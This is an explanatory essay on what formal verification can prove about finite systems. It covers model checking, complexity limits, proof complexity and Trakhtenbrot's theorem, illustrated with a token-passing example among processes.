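# What can be proved mechanically about finite systems, and where proof systems stop

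## What does it mean to derive a guarantee mechanically?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a chip or a communication protocol, meets a formally stated requirement, called a specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every run that the model of the system allows. A proof is mechanical if a machine can check each step from the shapes of the symbols, without anyone having to judge what they mean.

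The hope of deriving guarantees mechanically is older than the electronic computer. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any statement of first-order logic, a formal language that can express most of mathematics, and decide in finitely many steps whether it is true under every interpretation. They considered this "the main problem of mathematical logic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), Kurt Gödel supplied part of the answer in his 1930 doctoral thesis by giving axioms and rules from which every such universally true statement can be proved. A few years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that the decision procedure does not exist, so no general method can tell whether a given statement has a proof.

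### A token that several processes share

Take n processes, that is, programs running side by side, which all need the same printer. To keep two of them from printing at once, the designers introduce a single token. Only the process that holds it may print. Write T(x) for "process x holds the token". A step moves the token from a process a, which holds it, to a process b. After the step the holders are b and whoever else held the token before, apart from a. The guarantee that the designers want is:

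for all x and y, if T(x) and T(y) then x = y.

The formula means that no two processes ever hold the token at once. It is also true when no process holds the token, so a system that loses its token still meets the specification, even though it prints nothing. Designers who want exactly one holder have to add "there is an x with T(x)".

At any one moment the processes form a finite structure. Väänänen's *A Short Course on Finite Model Theory* defines this as a finite set of elements, the domain, together with a relation on that set for each name in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Here the domain could be three processes p1, p2 and p3, with a vocabulary that contains only T, and T true of p2 alone. When p2 passes the token to p3, the result is a new structure on the same domain. The vocabulary could also include N(x, y), for "x passes the token on to y", to record how the processes are connected.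 The elements can also be the states of a whole system, with a relation that links each state to the possible next ones.

A first-order sentence is a statement built from basic formulas such as T(x), N(x, y) and x = y using "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "for all x" and "there is an x", with every variable bound by a "for all" or "there is". These two phrases range over single elements of the domain, not over sets of elements or paths of arbitrary length. *Finite Model Theory* (2025), a University of Washington lecture course, includes a standard example. A first-order sentence can express that every pair of nodes in a graph is linked by a path of length two, but no first-order sentence can express that every pair is linked by a path of some length. A first-order sentence using N can therefore express that any process can get the token to any other in two passes, but not that any process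 can get it to any other eventually.

We determine whether a sentence is true in a structure by evaluating its parts. T(p2) is true if p2 is one of the elements of which T holds. An "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A "for all x" sentence is true if the rest of the sentence is true for every element. With three processes, we check the guarantee "for all x and y, if T(x) and T(y), then x = y" on nine pairs. If T holds only of p2, the only pair that makes "T(x) and T(y)" true is p2 with itself, where x = y, so the guarantee is true. If T also holds of p3, the pair (p2, p3) makes the guarantee false, so the structure with two holders is a counterexample.

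A sentence is finitely valid if it is true in every finite structure, whatever its size. The guarantee on its own is clearly not finitely valid, since the structure with two holders is finite and falsifies it. What the designers can hope to derive is a statement about steps. Write T′(x) for "x holds the token after the step". Then:

for all a and b, if the guarantee holds for T, and T(a), and for every x, T′(x) is true exactly when x = b or (T(x) and x ≠ a), then the guarantee holds for T′.

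To prove this, suppose x and y both hold the token after the step. Each is either b or an earlier holder other than a. But a held the token before the step, and by assumption no other process did, so x and y are both b, and x = y. The argument doesn't depend on n, so it holds for any number of processes. If the system starts with at most one holder and changes only by such steps, the guarantee always holds.

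This argument also works for infinitely many processes, but some statements depend on finiteness. An example from the Washington course can be restated in terms of tokens. Suppose each process passes the token to at most one other, each receives it from at most one, and some process receives it from nobody. If there are finitely many processes, then some process passes the token to nobody. A token that starts at a process with no supplier can never return to a process it has visited, because then either that process would have a second supplier or the starting process would have one after all. Since there are only finitely many processes, the token must eventually reach one that passes it to nobody. This can fail with infinitely many processes, because process 0 could pass the token to process 1, process 1 to process 2, and so on without end. The sentence "if these three conditions hold,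 some process passes the token to nobody" is therefore finitely valid but not valid, where valid means true in all structures, including infinite ones. A proof system that derives only valid sentences will never derive it, even though it is true of every system anyone could build.

### Deciding and listing

Sentences, programs and proofs are all finite texts, so an algorithm can take them as input. A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly answers whether a given text belongs to the set. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim showed that the set of valid sentences is decidable when the vocabulary has only one-place predicates, such as T, according to *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021), a machine-checked study of which statements about finite structures are decidable. The only predicates in the sentence about the step are T and T′, so a machine can determine whether it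 is valid without anyone having to think of the proof above. Löwenheim's result does not cover sentences that use a relation between two processes, such as N.

A set is recursively enumerable if some algorithm can list its members one by one, in any order, possibly forever. This is a weaker demand than decidability, because someone waiting for a particular text will eventually see it if it belongs to the set, but will otherwise wait forever without learning that it doesn't. The complement of a set of texts contains every text not in the set. If algorithms can list both a set and its complement, the set is decidable, because running the two side by side will eventually show which list contains a given text. Conversely, an algorithm that decides a set can produce both lists by checking every possible text in turn.

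The standard example of a set that a machine can list but not decide comes from the halting problem. It is the set of all pairs of a program and an input on which that program eventually stops. A machine can easily list these pairs by running all programs on all inputs in rotation, giving each a little more time in every round, and writing down each pair that finishes.

No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program h could. We could then build a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input and runs h to determine whether p halts when given its own text. If h outputs yes, q loops forever, and if h outputs no, q stops. Now consider what happens when q runs on its own text. If q halts, h outputs yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, h outputs no, so q stops. Both cases are contradictions, so h does not exist.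 Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains all real numbers. It also follows that no machine can list all the pairs of program and input that never halt, because we could decide whether any pair halts by searching that list and the list of halting pairs in parallel.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving the halting problem undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing digits, and proved among other things that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think it reasonable to give him qualified credit. The familiar self-referential argument appears in a 1952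 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

### Why a machine can list the theorems

A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom, and the rules must be just as mechanical to apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. A machine can therefore tell whether a given text is a proof by checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Proof assistants such as Coq, named in the title of the 2021 study, perform these checks.

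A machine that can check proofs can also list all theorems. It writes out every text of length one, then every text of length two, and so on, checks each text, and copies the last line of every proof onto a list. Every theorem has a proof of some finite length, so every theorem eventually appears. The theorems of any proof system are therefore recursively enumerable. In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) already relied on a machine of this kind, which numbers all possible proofs and works through them in order. The method is impractical for finding useful proofs because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, but it shows that the theorems can be listed in principle.

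A proof system is sound if it derives only true statements, and complete if it derives every true statement of the kind in question. Neither property is enough on its own, since a system with no theorems is sound and a system that derives every sentence is complete. If a system has both, a machine that lists its theorems lists exactly the true statements of that kind. So if no machine can list those truths, no proof system for them is both sound and complete. Gödel's system has both properties for the valid sentences, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no system can have both for the finitely valid ones.

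A sound and complete system may still not decide whether a given formula is valid. Turing pointed out that it would if, for every formula, either the formula or its negation were provable, because one could run the listing machine until one of the two appeared. This condition fails for finite validity. The token guarantee, "At most one process holds the token", is true in some finite structures and false in others, so neither it nor its negation is finitely valid. A sound system for finite validity would derive neither, and the search would never end. Löwenheim's method can decide a sentence this simple, but Church and Turing showed that no method can decide validity for all of first-order logic.

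### Three questions about guarantees

Arguments about the limits of verification often slide between three questions that have different answers.

One can ask whether a single finite system meets its specification, such as five processes wired in a particular way and following particular rules. One can also ask whether every member of an unbounded family does, such as the token systems for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, all built by the same recipe. Checking the sizes up to 1,000 leaves 1,001 open, so a claim about the family needs an argument that covers all sizes together, like the one about the step. Lastly, one can ask for a single algorithm that takes any system and any specification and always returns the right answer. This is a uniform problem, as are the halting problem and the problems covered by its generalisation, Rice's theorem.

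The word "undecidable" applies only to an infinite set of questions that a single algorithm must answer. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is never undecidable in this sense, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the correct answer, even if we don't know which. But there can be infinitely many questions about a single machine, one for each input. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the halting problem is already undecidable for one fixed machine with varying inputs, provided that the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program given to it as data.

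Turing considered the sequence whose n-th digit is 1 if machine number n goes on printing digits forever and 0 if it does not. No machine computes the whole sequence. As far as Turing knew, people might still be able to work out as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". They would eventually need an essentially new method to get further.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computability describes a program that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could have told whether it halts. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does, without using an algorithm that decides whether any given program halts.

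## What can be decided about one finite system?

A machine can settle every first-order sentence about one given finite structure by brute force. It handles "for all x" by checking every element and "there is an x" by searching for one that works, and it looks up basic formulas such as T(p2) in a finite table. With n elements and k nested quantifiers, it checks at most n^k combinations, so it always stops and the question is decidable. The token guarantee has two quantifiers, so a thousand processes require up to a million checks. A sentence with ten nested quantifiers could require 10^30 checks on the same thousand processes, too many for any computer to finish in a useful time.

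### Halting with a fixed amount of memory

Even halting is decidable when the memory has a fixed size. A machine with m bits, counting everything that can change (the data, the registers and the current position in the program), has 2^m possible configurations. In a deterministic program, the current configuration determines the next. If such a program is still running after 2^m steps, it has passed through 2^m + 1 configurations, so at least one has occurred twice. The program will therefore repeat the steps between those two occurrences forever and never halt. Running it for 2^m steps is thus enough to decide whether it halts.

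The diagonal argument does not rule out this decision procedure. The argument needs a program q that contains the procedure and runs on its own text. But the procedure must simulate m bits and count up to 2^m, which takes about m more bits. So q needs more than m bits, and the procedure does not cover it.

The number of steps grows exponentially with m. For m = 300, which is less than 40 bytes of memory, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10^80.

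### Searching the reachable states

Programs that run side by side are not deterministic in this sense, because any of them may take the next step. A checker therefore has to follow every possible step from every state it finds. This reachability search is the basic operation of model checking, the automatic comparison of a finite model with a specification.

In a ring of three processes, p1 passes the token to p2, p2 to p3 and p3 back to p1. A state is three digits, with 1 for each process that holds the token, so 100 means that only p1 holds it. There are 2^3 = 8 conceivable states, and the system starts in 100. The search keeps a list of states to examine and a record of all states found so far.

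| State examined | At most one holder? | Next state | Already found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 010 | no, add to list |
| 010 | yes | 001 | no, add to list |
| 001 | yes | 100 | yes |

The list is now empty, so the search is over. Only three of the eight states are reachable, and all three satisfy the guarantee. Four of the other five (110, 101, 011 and 111) violate it, but the system cannot reach them. The set of reachable states is also an inductive invariant, because it contains the starting state and no step leads out of it.

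Now suppose that a programmer forgets the line that removes the old token. If the mistake affects all three processes, the first step leads from 100 to 110, and the search stops there with a violation. If only p3 has the faulty code, the first two passes work as intended, and the search returns this counterexample:

100 → 010 → 001 → 101

In the last step, p3 gives the token to p1 and keeps it as well. A search that examines states in the order it found them always returns a shortest trace to a violation, which makes the fault easier to locate.

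The same method finds mistakes that people overlook. *Model Checking*, a one-day tutorial by Esparza and Merz, applies it to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret over an insecure network. The model contains Alice, Bob and an intruder, allows each honest party one run of the protocol, and has 8,279 reachable states. On a 295 MHz workstation, the tool built a compressed form of the state space in about two minutes, then found the shortest violation in about two seconds. In this violation, Alice starts a conversation with the intruder, who passes her messages on to Bob, and Bob ends up believing that he shares the secret with Alice. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years. If the search had found nothing, that would have shown only that there was no violation in this model, with its one run per honest party.

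### Properties of whole runs

The token guarantee concerns single states. Designers also want to know that a waiting process eventually gets the token, which first-order sentences cannot express. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed as a specification language in 1977, can express this and has two main forms.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes individual runs. G means "always from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". The formula G F T(p2) therefore requires that p2 get the token again and again. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

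Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching tree of possible futures. Each temporal operator follows A ("on every path") or E ("on some path"). For example, AG EF T(p1) means that from every reachable state, the token can still return to p1. LTL cannot express this kind of possibility because it cannot refer to runs that could have happened instead.

CTL also cannot express some properties, including the LTL formula F G p, which means that on every run p eventually becomes true for good. Esparza and Merz give an example with three states. In the first, p is true, and the system may stay there for any number of steps or forever. If it leaves, it passes through a second state where p is false and then remains forever in a third where p is true. Every run therefore satisfies F G p. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG p, requires each run to reach a state from which p can no longer become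 false. A run that stays in the first state never reaches one, because the system could still move to the second.

An algorithm checks a CTL formula by computing the set of states that satisfy each part, starting with the innermost. For EF T(p3) in the token ring, it starts with 001, adds 010, which has a step to 001, then adds 100, and stops because there are no more states to add. The computation always ends because a finite system has only finitely many states. The running time is proportional to |φ| · (|S| + |δ|), where |φ| is the length of the formula, |S| the number of states and |δ| the number of transitions.

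LTL requires a different method because its formulas concern infinite runs. The checker translates the negated formula into an automaton that recognises violating runs, runs the automaton and the system in step, and looks for a reachable cycle that amounts to a violation. Cycles suffice because an infinite run through finitely many states must repeat some of them. If a process may hold the token indefinitely, the checker finds the run that stays in state 100 forever and so violates G F T(p2). The running time is proportional to |K| · 2^|φ|, where |K| is the size of the system and |φ| is the length of the formula. A system with a million states and ten million transitions takes on the order of 55 million steps for a CTL formula of length 5, and up to about 350 million for an LTL formula of that length. Most specifications are short, so whether a check is feasible usually depends on the number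 of states rather than the exponential factor.

### Explicit graphs and compact descriptions

These resource requirements look modest because they assume that the checker receives a list of all the system's states and transitions. Engineers almost always write a program or design a circuit instead, and Esparza and Merz note that the state graph is usually exponentially larger than such a description. A circuit with 100 memory bits may fit on a page, but it has up to 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

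For systems described in this compact way, reachability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory at most polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. A problem in this class is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

Reachability is in PSPACE because a checker doesn't need to keep a record of the states it has found. To determine whether state t is reachable from s within 2^i steps, it tries every state u as a halfway point and checks whether u is reachable from s, and t from u, within 2^(i−1) steps each. The second check can reuse the memory of the first. Halving m times reduces the distance to a single step, and each level stores only a few states of m bits, so about m² bits suffice in total. The running time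 is enormous because the checker recomputes the same facts many times.

Completeness follows because any algorithm that uses polynomial memory can be treated as a finite system. Its memory contents are the states of a system with polynomially many bits, a small circuit can compute each step, and the algorithm answers yes exactly when the system reaches a certain state. Most complexity theorists expect that PSPACE contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, but nobody has proved it. Evaluating a first-order sentence is also PSPACE-complete when the sentence is part of the input, even over a domain with two elements.

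### Ways around state explosion

State explosion is the practical side of this result. If each process can be idle, waiting or printing, then n processes have 3^n combined states, which is more than a million for 13 processes and about 3.5 billion for 20. According to Esparza and Merz, explicit construction became difficult at around a million states. Later machines have raised that limit, but each additional process still triples the number of states.

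Part of the explosion comes from the order of unrelated steps. If ten processes each take one step that doesn't affect the others, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. When the specification has the same result for every order, it is enough to check one, which passes through 11 states. This method, called partial-order reduction, cut the Needham–Schroeder model from 8,279 states to 942.

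Symbolic model checking stores a formula for a set of states instead of storing the states one by one, as an explicit search would. The classic data structure is the binary decision diagram (BDD), which Randal Bryant introduced in this form in 1986. A BDD is a flow chart that tests one bit after another and ends in yes or no. The set of all states in which at least one of 100 processes holds the token has 2^100 − 1 members, but its BDD needs only 100 tests. It tests each process's bit in turn, ending in yes at the first 1 and in no if every bit is 0. The checker can form unions of such sets and compute their successors without listing the members. This works only as long as the diagrams stay small. Bryant later proved that the diagrams for multiplying two binary numbers grow exponentially, whatever order the bits are tested in.

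Bounded model checking gives up on the full set of reachable states and looks for violations of a fixed length k. It asks a SAT solver, a program that searches for values making a propositional formula true, to satisfy

Start(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and … and Step(s(k−1), sk) and Bad(sk).

Any solution is a counterexample trace. In the ring where only p3 is faulty, the formula has no solution for k = 0, 1 or 2, and for k = 3 it has the trace shown above. But finding no solution for one k proves nothing about longer runs. The method is a full proof only when k is large enough that every reachable state lies within k steps of the start, and this distance can be exponential in the number of bits. A counter with m bits that fails when all bits are 1 has no counterexample shorter than 2^m − 1 steps.

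Property-directed reachability, published by Aaron Bradley in 2011 and usually called IC3 after the first tool of its kind, searches for an inductive invariant that implies the specification. It builds the invariant from failed proof attempts. For example, if the specification for the correct ring requires only that p1 and p2 never both hold the token, it is true but not inductive, because the state 011 satisfies it and becomes 110 when p3 passes its token to p1. The algorithm therefore tries to show that 011 is unreachable and adds the condition that p2 and p3 never both hold the token. This condition can fail after a step from 101, so the algorithm also rules out that p1 and p3 both hold it. Together, the three conditions mean that there is at most one holder, which every step preserves, and this completes the proof. Each query to the SAT solver involves a single step of the system, so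 the algorithm never unrolls a run. The full algorithm keeps a separate list of conditions for the states reachable within one step, within two steps and so on. It stops when two neighbouring lists are identical or when a chain of bad states leads back to the start.

### What current tools manage

Annual competitions show roughly how well these methods work. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that in the main hardware contest, each tool had an hour on 16 cores and 120 GB of memory for each of 330 circuits. The winner, rIC3, solved 274 of them, with 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) explains that the tool has an IC3 engine at its core. The organisers had removed the problems that every participant could solve within ten seconds, so rIC3 would probably solve a higher share of ordinary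 circuits. When the track for properties such as "eventually" is included, 86 of the 594 problems were not solved by any tool.

Results are similar for other kinds of system. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,953 Petri nets, models in which markers move between places much as the token moves between processes. A supply-chain model new in 2026 came in sizes of up to 130,004 places. If each place could hold at most one marker, the largest version would have 2^130,004 conceivable states. Together, the tools computed 79% of the requested answers, with at most an hour and 16 GB of memory for each run.

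Software is harder. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest with 36,402 tasks on C programs, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time. A correct proof earned 2 points and a correct counterexample 1, while a wrong proof lost 32 and a false alarm 16. CPAchecker, which combines many of the methods above, earned about 61% of the possible points for finding violations and 43% for proofs. In the category drawn from real software, including Linux device drivers and a security module from Intel, it earned only 21%. Mopsa, a tool that approximates the possible values of variables, earned 38% there. Because of the penalties and the weighting of categories, these percentages are not shares of tasks solved. But the scoring rules are unlikely to explain such a large drop from the overall score to the score on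 real software.

The hardware contest also required evidence for each answer. A tool that found a violation had to supply the trace, and in the circuit tracks a tool that claimed safety had to supply a certificate, essentially an inductive invariant. An independent program checked the certificate, so users didn't have to trust the tool that produced it. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues studied the first contest with this rule in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* and found the certificates compact and quick to check. In 2025 the checks for the circuit tracks took 33 hours, against 900 hours of solving, and 9 of 992 safety certificates were wrong.

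### How long a proof has to be

A SAT solver's two possible answers require very different amounts of evidence. If a formula has a solution, that solution is a short certificate, as Worrell points out in his lecture notes. If it has none, the solver has to show that all of the exponentially many assignments fail. The rules in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) require a written proof that no solution exists, and a problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time, so the length of the shortest proof matters.

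Most SAT solvers rely on a single rule called resolution. From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B", where A and B are lists of alternatives. A resolution proof applies the rule until it reaches the empty list, which is a contradiction. When a solver that uses only this rule reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the record of its run amounts to a resolution proof. So if every resolution proof for a formula is long, the solver takes a long time, whatever search strategy it uses.

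Suppose that n + 1 processes each need one of n time slots on the printer and no two may share a slot. This is impossible by the pigeonhole principle, since n + 1 pigeons cannot each have one of n holes to themselves. As a propositional formula, the requirement has one condition for each process ("it prints in slot 1 or slot 2 or … or slot n") and one for each pair of processes in each slot ("they do not both print in this slot"). Eleven processes and ten slots give 561 conditions.

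Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of this impossibility. The lecture notes *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound* give his bound as 2^Ω(n), meaning that a proof takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0 and all large n. The formula is about n³ long, so this bound is not exponential in the formula's length. According to Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, later authors extended Haken's technique to obtain bounds that are.

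The difficulty lies in the proof system more than in the statement. Haken notes that extended resolution, which also permits abbreviations for new combinations of variables, has proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas. Such a proof removes one process and one slot at a time. The process that had the last slot takes the last process's slot, and the others keep theirs. If the old timetable had no clashes, the new one, with n processes and n − 1 slots, has none either. Repeating this leaves two processes sharing one slot without a clash, which is impossible. An abbreviation such as "i has slot s in the new timetable" keeps the formulas short from one round to the next.

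Does some stronger system have short proofs for everything? In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) made this question precise for tautologies, the propositional formulas that are true under every assignment. (A formula has no solution exactly when its negation is a tautology.) They defined a proof system as any method of writing proofs that can prove every tautology and nothing else, and whose proofs a machine can check in polynomial time. A system has short proofs if, for some polynomial p, every tautology of length n has a proof of length at most p(n). They showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

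NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a machine can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose no-answers have such certificates. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is in coNP, since one falsifying assignment shows that it is not. If some proof system had a short proof of every tautology, these proofs would be certificates for yes-answers, so the problem would be in NP too. Every problem in coNP translates into the tautology problem, so all of coNP would then lie in NP, and by swapping yes and no, the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have short certificates, and a proof system that accepts these certificates as proofs has a short proof of every tautology.

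Whether NP = coNP is an open question. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, and most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. A proof that they differ would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Cook and Reckhow observe that if P = NP, an algorithm could determine in polynomially many steps whether a mathematical statement has a proof of length n in ordinary set theory.

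For safety claims about circuits, short certificates would be even more surprising. Unreachability is PSPACE-complete, just like reachability, so if every safe circuit had a short certificate that a machine could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE. The shortest inductive invariant may be exponentially long, and even a short one needs a proof that every step preserves it, which is again a claim that some formula has no solution. One alternative to a written certificate is an interactive proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a powerful prover can convince a weak checker of any true PSPACE claim by answering a series of random questions, with only a tiny chance that the checker accepts a false claim. *iSMC* (2026) presents a BDD-based model checker with interactive certification.

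The token ring has a one-line certificate for any fixed number of processes, because "at most one holder" is inductive. For an arbitrary circuit with a few hundred bits, an algorithm will eventually determine correctly whether the circuit is safe, but nobody knows a general way to write a proof of safety that a person or machine could check in reasonable time.

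## Why can no proof system cover all finite structures?

By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a finite model, meaning a finite structure that makes it true. The proof constructs, for every Turing machine M, a sentence Run(M) that has a finite model exactly when M halts after starting on an empty tape. An algorithm that could always tell whether a sentence has a finite model would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Machines that start on an empty tape are enough for the proof, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

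### Describing a run in first-order logic

A Turing machine works on a tape, a row of cells that has a leftmost cell and is unlimited to the right. Each cell contains 0 or 1. The machine's head is on one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. The state and the digit under the head determine what the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. At the start, every cell contains 0 and the head is on the leftmost cell.

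The following machine M has two working states, A and B, and a halting state, Stop. It starts in A.

| State | Digit read | Digit written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | right | Stop |
| B | 0 or 1 | 1 | left | A |

M halts after three steps. Here is the whole run, with the digit under the head in bold:

| Time | State | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
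|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

This grid is a finite structure. Its domain is {0, 1, 2, 3}, and each element stands for both a time and a cell. The vocabulary contains x < y for the order, Head(t, c) for "at time t the head is on cell c", One(t, c) for "at time t cell c contains 1", and A(t), B(t) and Stop(t) for the state at time t. "y is next after x" is short for "x < y, and there is no z with x < z and z < y". The first element is the one with nothing before it, and the last is the one with nothing after it.

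Run(M) joins eight clauses with "and":

1. The relation < puts the elements in a single line, there is a first element, and every element except the last has a next one.
2. At every time, the machine is in exactly one state and the head is on exactly one cell.
3. If s is the first element, then A(s), Head(s, s) and, for all c, not One(s, c).
4. For all t, u, c and d, if u is next after t, d is next after c, A(t), Head(t, c) and not One(t, c), then One(u, c), Head(u, d) and B(u).
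5. For all t, u, c and d, if u is next after t, d is next after c, A(t), Head(t, c) and One(t, c), then One(u, c), Head(u, d) and Stop(u).
6. For all t, u, c and d, if u is next after t, c is next after d, B(t) and Head(t, c), then One(u, c), Head(u, d) and A(u).
7. For all t, u and c, if u is next after t and not Head(t, c), then One(u, c) is true exactly when One(t, c) is.
8. For all t, Stop(t) is true exactly when t is the last element.

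Clauses 4 to 6 are the three lines of M's table, and clause 7 requires every cell not under the head to stay unchanged. Another machine needs different clauses in place of 4 to 6, one for each line of its table. The University of Washington course builds its sentence the same way, with slightly different predicates.

If a machine halts after k steps, the numbers 0 to k, with the relations filled in from the run, form a finite model. The model has enough cells because the head moves only one cell per step, so it never passes cell k.

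Conversely, suppose the sentence has a finite model, and number its elements 0 to k in order. Clause 3 makes row 0 the starting position. The step clauses make each row follow from the previous one according to the machine's table, so row t describes the machine after t steps. By clause 8, the machine is in the halting state in row k, so it halts. This completes the proof.

Changing one word in M's table, so that B moves right instead of left, gives a machine M′ that never halts. It keeps writing a 1 and moving right, so A never finds a 1 under the head. A finite model of Run(M′) would need a last row in state Stop, but M′ never reaches that state. Run(M′) therefore has no finite model, so "not Run(M′)" is true in every finite structure. In general, "not Run(M)" is finitely valid exactly when M runs forever.

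### Why no machine can list the finitely valid sentences

A machine can list all sentences that have a finite counterexample. In round n, it evaluates each of the first n sentences in every structure with at most n elements and lists those that are false in at least one. Each round ends because there are only finitely many such structures if we ignore the names of their elements. Every sentence that is false in some finite structure therefore eventually appears on the list.

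If a machine could also list the finitely valid sentences, finite validity would be decidable, since machines could list both the set and its complement. We could then decide whether any machine M halts by applying the decision procedure to "not Run(M)". So no machine can list the finitely valid sentences. But a machine can list the theorems of any proof system, so every sound proof system fails to derive some finitely valid sentence. Gurevich (2023) uses the same argument in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* to conclude that finite validity has no reasonable deductive system.

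A sound system always fails to prove infinitely many sentences that are true in every finite structure. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them as axioms and get a sound and complete system, which is impossible. Some of the missing sentences have the form "not Run(M)". Otherwise, a machine could list all the machines that never halt by searching the theorems for sentences of this form, and no machine can do that.

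The theorem also shows that no algorithm can compute, for every sentence, a size limit for the search for a finite model. If an algorithm could compute a size such that the sentence either has a model no larger than that or has no finite model, then checking all structures up to that size would decide whether the sentence has a finite model. For sentences with only one-place predicates, the University of Washington course gives such a size, (k + 1) · 2^n for k variables and n predicates. The earlier sentence about passing the token has four variables and two predicates, T and T′, so if it had a counterexample, it would have one with at most 20 processes. Once sentences can also use a relation between two processes, such as N, no such size can be computed for all of them.

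### Why infinite structures make the problem easier

Gödel's completeness theorem states that every sentence true in all structures, finite or infinite, has a proof in his system. A machine can therefore list these sentences. Truth in all structures is easier to establish than truth in all finite structures. Some sentences have only infinite counterexamples, so they are true in all finite structures but not in all structures. A complete proof system for finite structures would have to derive these sentences too.

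"Not Run(M′)" is one of them. It has no finite counterexample, but it has an infinite one, whose domain is the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on and whose rows record the endless run of M′. This structure has no last element and M′ never reaches the state Stop, so clause 8 is true. The other seven clauses are also true, so Run(M′) is true in this structure and its negation is false. Gödel's system is sound for all structures, so it can't derive "not Run(M′)". The same is true for every other machine that never halts.

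The difference comes down to what kind of evidence can exist:

| Question | Finite evidence for yes | Finite evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence true in all structures? | a proof | none in general |
| Is the sentence true in all finite structures? | none in general | a counterexample |

We cannot restrict Gödel's system to finite structures by adding an axiom that means "the domain is finite", because no first-order axiom, or even infinite set of axioms, expresses this. The reason is the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model whenever every finite subset of it has one. Compactness follows from completeness. If a set of sentences has no model, a contradiction follows from it, and by Gödel's theorem that contradiction can be proved from the set. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences have no model.

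Compactness fails if we allow only finite models. For each n, let E(n) be the sentence "there are at least n elements". E(3), for example, is "there are x, y and z with x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z". Any finite selection of these sentences has a largest n, and a system with n elements satisfies them all, but no finite system satisfies E(n) for every n.

Suppose a set of axioms were true in exactly the finite structures, and we add all the sentences E(n) to it. Every finite subset of the combined set has a finite model. By compactness, the whole set has a model, which must be infinite because it satisfies every E(n). So an infinite structure satisfies the original axioms, which contradicts the assumption. Other classical theorems also fail when restricted to finite structures. Gurevich found counterexamples to several, including Beth's theorem, which guarantees an explicit definition for any relation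 that a set of axioms determines uniquely.

### Stronger forms of the theorem

Run(M) uses several relations, but a single two-place relation is enough for undecidability. A structure with several relations can be translated into a graph, whose only relation is "there is an arrow from x to y". Each original element gets an arrow to itself. Each fact, such as Head(t, c), gets a new node m without such an arrow, with one arrow from t to m and another from m to c. The length of a short tail of further nodes attached to m shows which relation is meant, say one node for Head and two for One. First-order formulas can define these patterns, so every sentence about the original structure can be translated into a sentence about arrows. Undecidability therefore affects even specifications that mention only which process passes the token to which.

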